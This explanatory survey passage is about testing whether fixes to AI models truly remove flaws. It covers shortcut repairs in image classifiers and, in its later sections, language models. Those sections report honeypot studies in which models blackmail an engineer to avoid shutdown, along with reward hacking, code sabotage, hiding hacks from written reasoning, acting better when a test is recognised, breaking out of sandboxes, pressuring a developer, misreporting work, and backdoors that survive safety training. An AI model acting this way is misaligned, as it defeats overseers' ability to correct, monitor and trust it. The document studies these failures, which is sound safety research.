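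Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions. In the original training data, nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. For retraining and testing, they pasted patches onto some malignant photographs.

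| Group | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy in the lowest-scoring group rose from 64.4% to 77.7%, but the results don't fit well with the removal of a patch shortcut. The original network was equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a patch, so patches don't explain its errors on those lesions. Benign lesions were more than seven times as common in training, which may instead have led the network to classify too few lesions as malignant. Retraining on groups of equal size would correct that, but would also cause more false alarms among benign lesions without a patch.

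After retraining, a pasted patch made the network more likely to recognise a malignant lesion. Pasted patches may look different from real ones, and every patch on a malignant example in the retraining set was pasted. The new last layer could therefore have learned that a pasted patch means cancer, a shortcut the first network didn't have.

Le and colleagues also looked at individual neurons. Retraining had set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, which removed many neurons that responded mainly to patches. Some of the remaining neurons responded to the lesion when it appeared alone, but to the patch instead when one was present. Retraining the last layer can only change the weight on such a neuron's whole output, so it can't separate the response to lesions from the response to patches. This evidence comes from heatmaps of each neuron's activity, which Le and colleagues acknowledge may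 be inaccurate.

### Erasing a property

To find out whether a model uses what it encodes, researchers can change the activations and watch the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by erasing a property:

1. Train a linear probe to read the property from the activations at one layer.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common value.
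4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and see how its output changes.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which predicted the right word about 94% of the time before they erased anything. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
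|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start, but erasing this information did not harm the model's ability to predict words. Erasing grammatical relations, which were harder to detect, almost destroyed that ability. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was only 0.09.

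The random control shows that most of the fall in accuracy has nothing to do with the property. BERT represents each word with 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves very little. Removing that many at random lowered accuracy to 12.3%.

Elazar and colleagues ran a second control to check whether the erasure had also removed other information. They gave the model the erased property back as an extra input and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech, to 97.3%. It reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so that erasure had also removed other useful information.

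The lack of an effect is also hard to interpret. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one. When the target word was hidden, as it usually is in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%. Erasing a feature at one layer can therefore leave accuracy unchanged even if the model depends on that feature at other layers or under other conditions.

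### What linear erasure leaves behind

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a gentler form of erasure with a mathematical guarantee. It proves that no linear predictor can get a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the feature. It then derives the smallest change that makes the averages equal:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

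Here x is the activation vector and μ is its average. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the feature, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no feature such as land or water, the formula removes at most one direction, while some of the amnesic tests removed hundreds.

Activations can have the same average for land and water backgrounds and still carry information about which one is present. Suppose one activation is 0 for every land background and either +1 or −1, equally often, for water. Both averages are 0, so the erasure removes nothing. But a later layer that responds to the activation's size and ignores its sign can tell land from water perfectly.

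Information about the background can also survive within each class, a problem that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines. Suppose an activation is +1 on water and −1 on land for waterbirds, and the signs are reversed for landbirds. If all four groups are equally common, the activation averages 0 on both backgrounds. A later layer can still recover the background by combining the activation with the bird's class. A linear probe trained on all the pictures together would not detect the background, but one trained only on the waterbirds would.

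Erasure can also remove too much. In an invented example, one activation records the bird, as +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and another records the background, as +1 for water and −1 for land. If both kinds of bird are equally common and the background matches the bird 95% of the time, the two activations have a correlation of 0.9. LEACE deletes the background activation and subtracts 0.9 times its value from the bird activation. For a waterbird on water, the bird activation falls from 1 to 0.1, so a little noise could obscure which kind of bird it is. Balanced data avoids this problem because the correlation is zero. A related method, SPLINCE, is designed to erase the feature while preserving the representation's covariance with the task label.

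Later layers may also rebuild a feature from traces that a linear method cannot detect. *LEACE* therefore includes a procedure called concept scrubbing, which applies the erasure at each layer in turn. This blocks more ways of rebuilding the feature, but the guarantee at each layer still covers only linear predictors.

An erasure test on a repaired model is most informative when the erasure changes the model's answers. If erasing the background changes them far more than a random removal of the same size does, the model is probably still using the background or something closely tied to it. If the answers don't change, the model may have stopped using the background, or the erasure may have missed some of it.

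### Swapping activations

Activation swapping, often called activation patching, copies values from one run of a model into another. In an earlier invented example, a duck scored 5 on water and 1 on land. A researcher can save the activations from the land picture, run the model on the water picture, and replace the activations of one group of neurons with the saved values. If the score falls from 5 to 2, that group accounts for three of the four points that the background contributes.

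The copied values come from a real input, so they are less artificial than activations with a direction deleted, although the model might never produce the mixture of two runs on its own. The method also depends on how well the two pictures match, because if the land version is slightly blurred, the swap transfers the effect of the blur too. If researchers swap every activation in a layer through which all information must pass, the output will become that of the other picture, so only swaps of part of a layer are useful.

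If a swap changes the output, that is direct evidence that the swapped neurons influence it for that pair of inputs. If the output stays the same, the evidence that they have no influence is weaker, because the model may have a backup pathway. Suppose two neurons both detect water and the next layer uses whichever signal is larger. Replacing either one alone leaves the duck's score at 5, while replacing both lowers it to 1. Testing the neurons one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither affects the score.

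### Switching off features that people can interpret

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to know what a swap has changed. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses finer units that people can often interpret. They come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers then find which features causally contribute to a classifier's output.

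Their repair method, SHIFT, has a person look through these features and switch off any that are irrelevant to the task. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone is a doctor or a nurse partly from gender. A person would switch off features that detect feminine pronouns and keep those that respond to descriptions of the work. Marks and colleagues report that SHIFT improved a classifier's generalization.

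Last-layer retraining uses a balanced dataset to determine which features lose their weight, while in SHIFT a person chooses them and can notice a shortcut that nobody had labelled. SHIFT's result depends on that person's judgement and on how well the listed features cover what the model computes. A feature that seems to detect pronouns may also carry information about the job, and gender may be spread over features that nobody recognised as related to it. Better accuracy on conflicting examples would be evidence that the repair worked, but it wouldn't show that gender had stopped affecting the answer entirely.

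### Which layers carry the shortcut

If a shortcut were confined to one layer, developers could inspect or repair that layer alone. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested this with three image tasks and four network designs. They divided each network into six blocks and trained pairs of networks side by side, so that some blocks learned from skewed data and others from clean data, in which the spurious feature was unrelated to the label.

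The table shows results for one of these networks on Waterbirds, where the background matched the bird in more than 99% of the skewed pictures. The two middle figures are calculated from the reported share of the extra error for each block.

| Part of the network trained on skewed pictures | Error on clean test pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| Last layer only | about 2% |
| Everything except the last layer | about 7.5% |
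| Everything | 18.2% |

Training only the last layer on clean pictures avoided about two-thirds of the extra errors. Across the three tasks and four designs, with similarly strong skews, the figure ranged from 67% to 88%. This is consistent with the success of last-layer retraining, but it also shows that the method leaves some of the damage in place.

The second row is relevant to whether leftover encoding matters. When the earlier layers had learned from clean pictures, a last layer trained on skewed ones added almost no errors. A network with sound features can therefore tolerate a badly trained last layer, at least on this task, but retraining only the last layer does not provide this tolerance.

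Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that earlier blocks mostly encode the spurious feature and later ones mostly lose the intended feature. Where the spurious feature enters also depends on the shortcut. A watermark in the corner of a picture tended to enter in earlier blocks than the link between gender and hair colour, which entered mainly in the fifth of the six blocks.

No single block accounted for a whole shortcut. In one network with a watermark shortcut, researchers trained each block in turn on clean data and the other five on skewed data. The most effective clean block removed 49% of the extra error, but the six reductions added up to about 151%. The blocks work together, so a clean block in one place fixes some of the same errors as a clean block in another. For the same reason, a test that changes one layer at a time can't measure how much of a shortcut that layer holds.

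### What heatmaps can miss

A heatmap colours the parts of an image by their estimated influence on the model's output. Heatmaps helped expose the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, so they may also seem a good way to check, after a repair, that the colour has moved from the background to the bird.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this kind of evidence on models with known flaws. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of training images. To check whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as flawed if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class linked to the signal, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

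They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the planted tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. On hand X-rays, four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for flawed models and between 0.46 and 0.61 for sound models, which ignored the tag. On dog photographs, the ranges were 0.71 to 0.88 for flawed models and 0.73 to 0.81 for sound ones. A heatmap that highlighted the tag was therefore poor evidence that the model used it. None of the methods reliably showed when a model relied on the blurred background.

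Heatmaps are even less useful when nobody suspects the tag, because a heatmap of an image without a tag can't highlight one. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier. Among people who hadn't been told about possible spurious signals, the median rating for a flawed model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The median fell to 2 only for people who knew what to look for and used a method that tests the influence of a named concept.

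*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to evaluate explanations and argues that some may detect unknown spurious correlations after all. The two sides disagree about how often explanations can give useful warning of such correlations. On either side's evidence, a heatmap that shows no sign of a shortcut doesn't prove that the shortcut is gone.

### Intervening on image regions

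Achara and colleagues compare heatmaps across three networks rather than judging them by eye: the network being audited, one trained on the same task with balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspect attribute, such as a patient's sex. If the audited network focuses on the same regions as the attribute network more than the balanced network does, those regions may contain a shortcut. This comparison can locate cues that people can't see, but the evidence is correlational.

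In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) grouped images with similar patterns and used each group's maps to choose which regions to change when testing a fixed, trained network. In one set of tests, they masked an eighth of each image. In another, they turned down the network's internal activations for shortcut regions and turned up those for regions relevant to the task. They repeated the activation changes up to five times, recalculating the maps each time. After the first round, they only turned down shortcut regions.

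The table gives results for one network design. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups, in percentage points. In the X-ray task, the network had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the suspect attribute was recorded sex.

| Intervention | Birds: accuracy | Birds: gap | X-rays: accuracy | X-rays: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 41.6 | 79.8% | 36.9 |
| Mask shortcut regions | 82.5% | 42.5 | 80.9% | 29.6 |
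| Mask random regions | 78.8% | 53.9 | 73.3% | 60.1 |
| Mask task regions | 62.9% | 81.9 | 68.5% | 58.3 |
| Internal change, one round | 85.1% | 31.9 | 83.0% | 24.1 |
| Internal change, five rounds | 85.9% | 23.9 | 79.4% | 16.6 |

Masking the task regions reduced accuracy the most, which suggests that the maps had found areas the networks needed. But random masks widened the X-ray gap about as much. The researchers warn that masking is inconclusive because a masked image differs from anything in the training data. The blank area can also affect the prediction. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a network trained on the digits 0 and 1 may treat an empty space as a 1, which usually has fewer white pixels.

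The internal changes narrowed the gap on both tasks without retraining. When the researchers shuffled the locations of the shortcut regions before turning them down, the gap grew by 7.1 points for birds and stayed the same for X-rays, so the choice of region mattered.

After five rounds, the score for agreement with the attribute network was close to zero on both tasks (−0.019 for birds and 0.003 for X-rays). By that measure, the shortcuts had almost disappeared. Yet the gaps were still 23.9 points for birds and 16.6 for X-rays, compared with about 6 and 10 for networks of the same design trained on balanced data.

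## Unwanted behaviour trained out of language models

A language model's flaw is often something it does, not a cue it relies on. For example, a coding assistant may rewrite the tests that check its program so that they always pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the work the grader is supposed to measure. Developers usually train the model further to favour better behaviour, then measure how often it misbehaves on prompts it has not seen.

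The pass rate on these new prompts serves as held-out accuracy and has the same weakness. If the new prompts resemble the training prompts, a model may behave well on both and still misbehave on other kinds of prompt. If a model passes all of 1,000 prompts drawn at random from one source, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate on that source is about 0.3%, but the result sets no limit for other kinds of prompt.

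### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested models from several companies in fictional ethical dilemmas. Some took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. Its main measure is how often a model takes the harmful option, averaged across three honeypots, which are scenarios built to tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time.

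The researchers first generated many dilemmas with a similar structure and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that avoided the harmful option. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully and act openly within established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. These responses were more likely to explain the ethical reasons for the choice, and training on them lowered the rate much more.

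A third dataset used a different situation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the AI has no harmful action to take and no tools to use. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

| Training examples added | Harmful choices in the honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, harmful option avoided | 15% |
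| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |
| Advice to users, with the final rewrite | 0–1% |

On this test, the advice dataset did as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. On a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour, training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Testing only on new honeypots would have missed this difference.

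Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. The controlled experiment is better evidence because these two models differ in many other ways.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on cases like those in a test also makes the test an unreliable measure of its general behaviour. Before the training, a low honeypot score was some evidence that the model behaved well in general, because it had not been trained directly to achieve that score. Afterwards, the model could score well whether or not its behaviour had improved elsewhere.

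The experiment doesn't fully explain why the advice dataset worked. Being unlike the test was not enough, because the answers had little effect without the final rewrite. Ethical reasoning was not enough either, because the dilemmas that included it did not improve the audit results. The combination seems to matter, but the researchers say they don't fully understand several of their results.

### Why safety training may not reach a new setting

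Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was a gap in Claude's safety training. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic did nearly all of this training on chats in which the model had no tools. In a scenario where it could send emails and take other actions, the model may have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like a fictional AI.

They found some support for this by changing the AI's name in one scenario. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI was not called Claude, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on the name. This resembles a counterfactual test on an image because the rest of the scenario stayed the same.

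Another experiment added tool descriptions to ordinary safety-training chats and made the background instructions more varied. The users' requests stayed the same and none required a tool, but honeypot scores improved faster than with the original chats. The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. In one version, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

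These results are the most encouraging for the usual inference that a better held-out score means the flaw was removed. If a model's test score improves after training that contains nothing like the test, the model can't simply have learned to handle that kind of test, so the improvement must have carried over from something else. But it might not carry over to every setting. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training that encourages it.

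In a 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of Anthropic's own coding exercises. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, including the code for the study itself. After standard safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well on chat-style evaluations but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which it used tools and took actions.

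A test made up mostly of chat prompts would hide this difference, just as overall accuracy can hide a classifier's errors in a small group.

According to *reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an rl only*, three remedies worked in the Anthropic study: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer leads to sabotage and other misbehaviour. A developer who measured only sabotage might therefore think that the cheating had gone too.

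The wider misbehaviour may depend on the model and the training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce the study with publicly available models. The models consistently learned to cheat, but showed other misbehaviour only on some evaluations. When the researchers added a penalty in some runs for moving too far from the starting model, the models still cheated, but their written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

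### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. If training changes what a model writes there, fewer signs of cheating may not mean less cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

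- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% drop is in the number of these terms, not the number of hacks. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly mentioned hacks would have fallen from about 89 to 80, a drop of only about 10%. Most of the 61% drop would then have come from the model using fewer of these terms when it did mention a hack.

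In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, although one small run of each kind can't show how large the effect would usually be. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

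Repairing an image classifier can move its errors to a different group of pictures, where a suitable test can still find them. This penalty instead weakened the evidence that developers use to look for the flaw. They could still detect it by checking the solutions directly, which is how Google found that signs of hacking had increased.

### Models that recognise a test

A classifier has no way to behave well just because someone is testing it. A language model may, if it picks up signs of a test in the prompt and has learned to act differently when they are present. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is then a mixture:

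measured rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Here r is the share of test prompts that the model recognises as tests, a is its rate of misbehaviour on those prompts, and b is its rate on the rest. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it recognises a test and 40% of the time when it does not. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the measured rate is 33%. If its successor recognises 95% of them and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to about 7%. In ordinary use, where neither model mistakes prompts for tests, both would still misbehave 40% of the time.

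Recognition causes no error if a and b are equal. A model can recognise that it is probably in a test and still behave exactly as it otherwise would. The size of the problem therefore depends on how much recognition changes behaviour, which is harder to measure than recognition itself.

Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model) in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The new model also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, so part of the drop might come from better recognition of tests.

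The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on a version of the model before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model could have considered this without believing it, and even believing it would not show that the model acted differently as a result.

Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. An investigator uses interpretability tools to examine the model's activations, and a judge scores how strongly awareness of a test is connected to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold for such a connection, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic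 gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Test recognition probably doesn't explain the whole improvement in the sandbox. Claude Opus 5.5 used outside files or credentials in 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same as Mythos 5.2, but its awareness figure was lower, at 36%. This comparison is weak because the awareness figures come from a different set of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation in which Mythos 5 pressured a real developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI, which have both studied the models closely, disagree about whether this is due to better training or to awareness of being tested.

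### Telling the model that it is a test

A counterfactual test can help separate these explanations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a honeypot on which two Claude models often cheated and added one line at the start of the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate, original prompt | Cheating rate, with the added line |
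|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less on both versions, by 23 points on the original prompt and by 46 points when the prompt announced a test. A benchmark made up of obvious tests would therefore have exaggerated the improvement. The original prompt may exaggerate it too, because Fable 5.2 might have recognised some of those runs as tests without being told.

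On a broader set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grader had exploitable flaws. The author's impression is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders and misreports what it has done about as often as Opus 5.5 does. Some runs first looked like grader mistakes because Fable 5.2 had described its solutions as honest, but those descriptions did not match its code.

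These experiments took a couple of days, and the author calls them very tentative. The added line changed only one honeypot, so the effect could differ in size elsewhere. The method is still good because it directly measures the difference between a and b. Researchers can also try to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, but this has the same limits as other interventions on activations.

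Monitoring a model in ordinary use would avoid some of these problems, but it relies on the model's actions and reasoning to reveal what it is doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

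Researchers need a model with a known flaw to test whether safety training can hide a behaviour without removing it. They can plant the flaw as a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model can then score perfectly on a test without the trigger while still having the backdoor.

In 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues built such models for *Sleeper Agents*. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted weaknesses when the prompt gave 2024. The backdoor survived several standard kinds of safety training. One of these was adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave on them. This could teach the model to recognise its true trigger more precisely, so that it misbehaved less often on the prompts the researchers had found while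 the trigger still worked.

The researchers could detect this failure because they knew the trigger. Developers who don't know it need a test that doesn't depend on finding the right prompt.

### Relearning tests

A relearning test measures how easily a behaviour comes back. Researchers briefly retrain the repaired model on a small amount of data, then test it on examples not in that data. If the old behaviour or knowledge returns much faster than a model could learn it from scratch, the repair suppressed it but left much of what produced it in the model's parameters.

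Such a test comes closer to measuring what a model encodes than what it relies on. A model could retain a suppressed behaviour and never show it while in use. But further training could bring the behaviour back. Developers and customers often train a model further, and anyone can retrain one whose parameters are public.

Min, Qin and colleagues applied this idea to image classifiers in 2024, in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of pictures with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Existing defences lowered this rate so much that the backdoor seemed to be gone. The researchers then retrained the repaired classifiers on a very small number of pictures that contained the trigger and had the attacker's label, and the backdoor quickly returned.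 They also reactivated it without retraining, by sending queries to a repaired classifier.

Their explanation is that the defences had not moved the classifiers' parameters far enough from the backdoored version. A short step back along the path to the backdoored parameters was enough to restore the behaviour. Their own defence pushes the model further away along this path, which makes the backdoor harder to relearn.

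### Facts that the retraining did not teach

Unlearning methods try to remove specific knowledge from a language model, such as how to make a biological weapon, without harming its other abilities. Developers usually judge these methods by whether the model can still answer questions on the subject. In a relearning test, researchers retrain the model to see whether the knowledge returns, but a model that answers questions about viruses after being retrained on facts about viruses may have learned the answers from the new data.

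Deeb and Roger designed around this problem in 2024, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Their procedure works as follows:

1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some does not help anyone guess the rest.
2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on one part of the collection.
4. Test it on the other part, which the retraining data did not contain.

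This retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning on knowledge acquired in pretraining, the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. The new data could not have supplied the missing facts, so the information must still have been in the parameters.

The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery, because the questions were multiple choice and a model that knows nothing would still guess some correctly. Suppose a model originally answered 80% of four-option questions correctly and fell to the guessing rate of 25% after unlearning. Recovering to 88% of its original accuracy would bring it to about 70%, which means it would have regained about 83% of the accuracy it had lost.

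Deeb and Roger also found signs that knowledge is harder to remove if the model learned it in pretraining than if researchers added it later by fine-tuning, a shorter stage of further training. Testing an unlearning method on facts planted by fine-tuning may therefore make it look more thorough than it is. The same could be true of behaviours that researchers plant for an experiment.

Another way to rule out new learning is to retrain on something unrelated. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, by Łucki, Wei and colleagues and also from 2024, tested this on RMU, a leading method that disrupts a model's activations when a dangerous topic comes up. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples recovered most of the hazardous abilities. Those examples can't teach a model much about biology, so they must have undone the disruption.

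In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues retrained models on data loosely related to what the models were supposed to have unlearned. After retraining on public medical articles, one model again produced harmful information about biological weapons. After retraining on general information about the Harry Potter series, another reproduced text from the books word for word. The second result is the clearer sign of suppressed knowledge, because a general description of a novel does not contain its exact wording, while medical articles might supply some of the missing biology.

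### Is the model just a fast learner?

Capable models learn many things quickly, including things they never knew, so fast relearning might only reflect general ability. Every good model would then fail the test. This objection is weaker when the retraining data are unrelated to what the model relearns. It is much stronger for behaviours, because a few examples of cheating may be enough to teach any model to cheat.

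A control can show whether the flaw was removed. Researchers retrain a similar model that never had it, using the same data and settings, and compare how quickly the two models change. The invented figures below show how often four models cheat after retraining on different numbers of examples.

| Model | No retraining | 10 examples | 100 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, flawed | 60% | 61% | 62% | 64% |
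| After repair A | 2% | 44% | 58% | 63% |
| After repair B | 2% | 5% | 21% | 62% |
| Never flawed | 2% | 4% | 20% | 62% |

Both repairs look perfect before retraining. Repair A had only suppressed the cheating, since it returns after ten examples that barely affect the control, the model that never cheated. Repair B is hard to tell apart from the control, which is about the best result a relearning test can give. The last column doesn't help to judge the repairs, because with enough examples all four models learn to cheat. Without the control, a tester who saw repair B reach 21% after 100 examples might have wrongly concluded that the old behaviour was coming back.

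Lee, Foote and colleagues made this comparison with real models in 2025, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They took a model that had been trained on the unwanted material and trained it to imitate one that had not. This is an idealised form of unlearning, because its target is the behaviour of a model without the flaw. Yet a few steps of fine-tuning could bring the unwanted ability back. Tests of ordinary outputs could not reliably have revealed this difference between the two models, because the imitation training had made those outputs so similar.

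The result changed when they trained a new model, with random starting parameters, to imitate the repaired one. The new model copied the repaired behaviour but not the hidden ability, which direct training had not removed. This kind of imitation, called distillation, does not always help. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, copying a repaired classifier into a smaller one made it somewhat less robust. A version that needs less computation adds noise to the repaired model's parameters before the imitation begins. At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as retraining from scratch on filtered data did, with 60% to 80% of the computation.

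*Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides a larger-scale control. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The models kept their other abilities, but resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. This was over ten times better than existing methods that try to remove the knowledge after pretraining. General ability alone therefore does not let a model acquire this knowledge quickly, so a repaired model that recovers it after a handful of examples more likely kept it than learned it again.

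### Relearning a behaviour

Behaviours are harder to test in this way than facts, because researchers can't hold back half of a tendency to deceive as they can half of a list of facts. Retraining can also create a broad flaw that wasn't there before. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave harmful advice and deceptive answers on subjects unrelated to programming. If a repaired model changed in this way after retraining, a tester might conclude that its old misbehaviour had returned, even though the new training could have caused the change.

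A suitable control may not exist either. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude's tendency to blackmail in the fictional dilemmas came from pretraining, perhaps from science fiction about dangerous AIs. If so, any model pretrained on similar text might have the same tendency, and developers would have to pretrain on different text to get a model that never had it. They could use a smaller model for the comparison, but it may learn at a different speed.

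Testers can at least check whether their method works on models known to have a suppressed ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built models for this purpose in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). The models performed well only if the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a weaker model. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore their full ability without the password. If a relearning test can't unlock a model like this, its failure to revive a behaviour in another model is weak evidence that the behaviour was removed.

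Slow relearning is also weaker evidence than fast relearning. A model may relearn slowly because the testers chose the wrong data or training speed, or because the repair was designed to make later fine-tuning difficult. Qi, Wei and colleagues examined such repairs in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the fine-tuning setup could defeat protections that had seemed durable. Testers therefore need to try several kinds of data and training settings, and do the same with the control model.

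Fine-tuning can bring back suppressed behaviour even when nobody intends it to. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Training on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and made the model comply with many requests it had previously refused. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets also weakened its refusals, though less. A customer who adapted the model to an ordinary task could have accidentally undone some of its safety training, and testing it on that task would not have shown the change.
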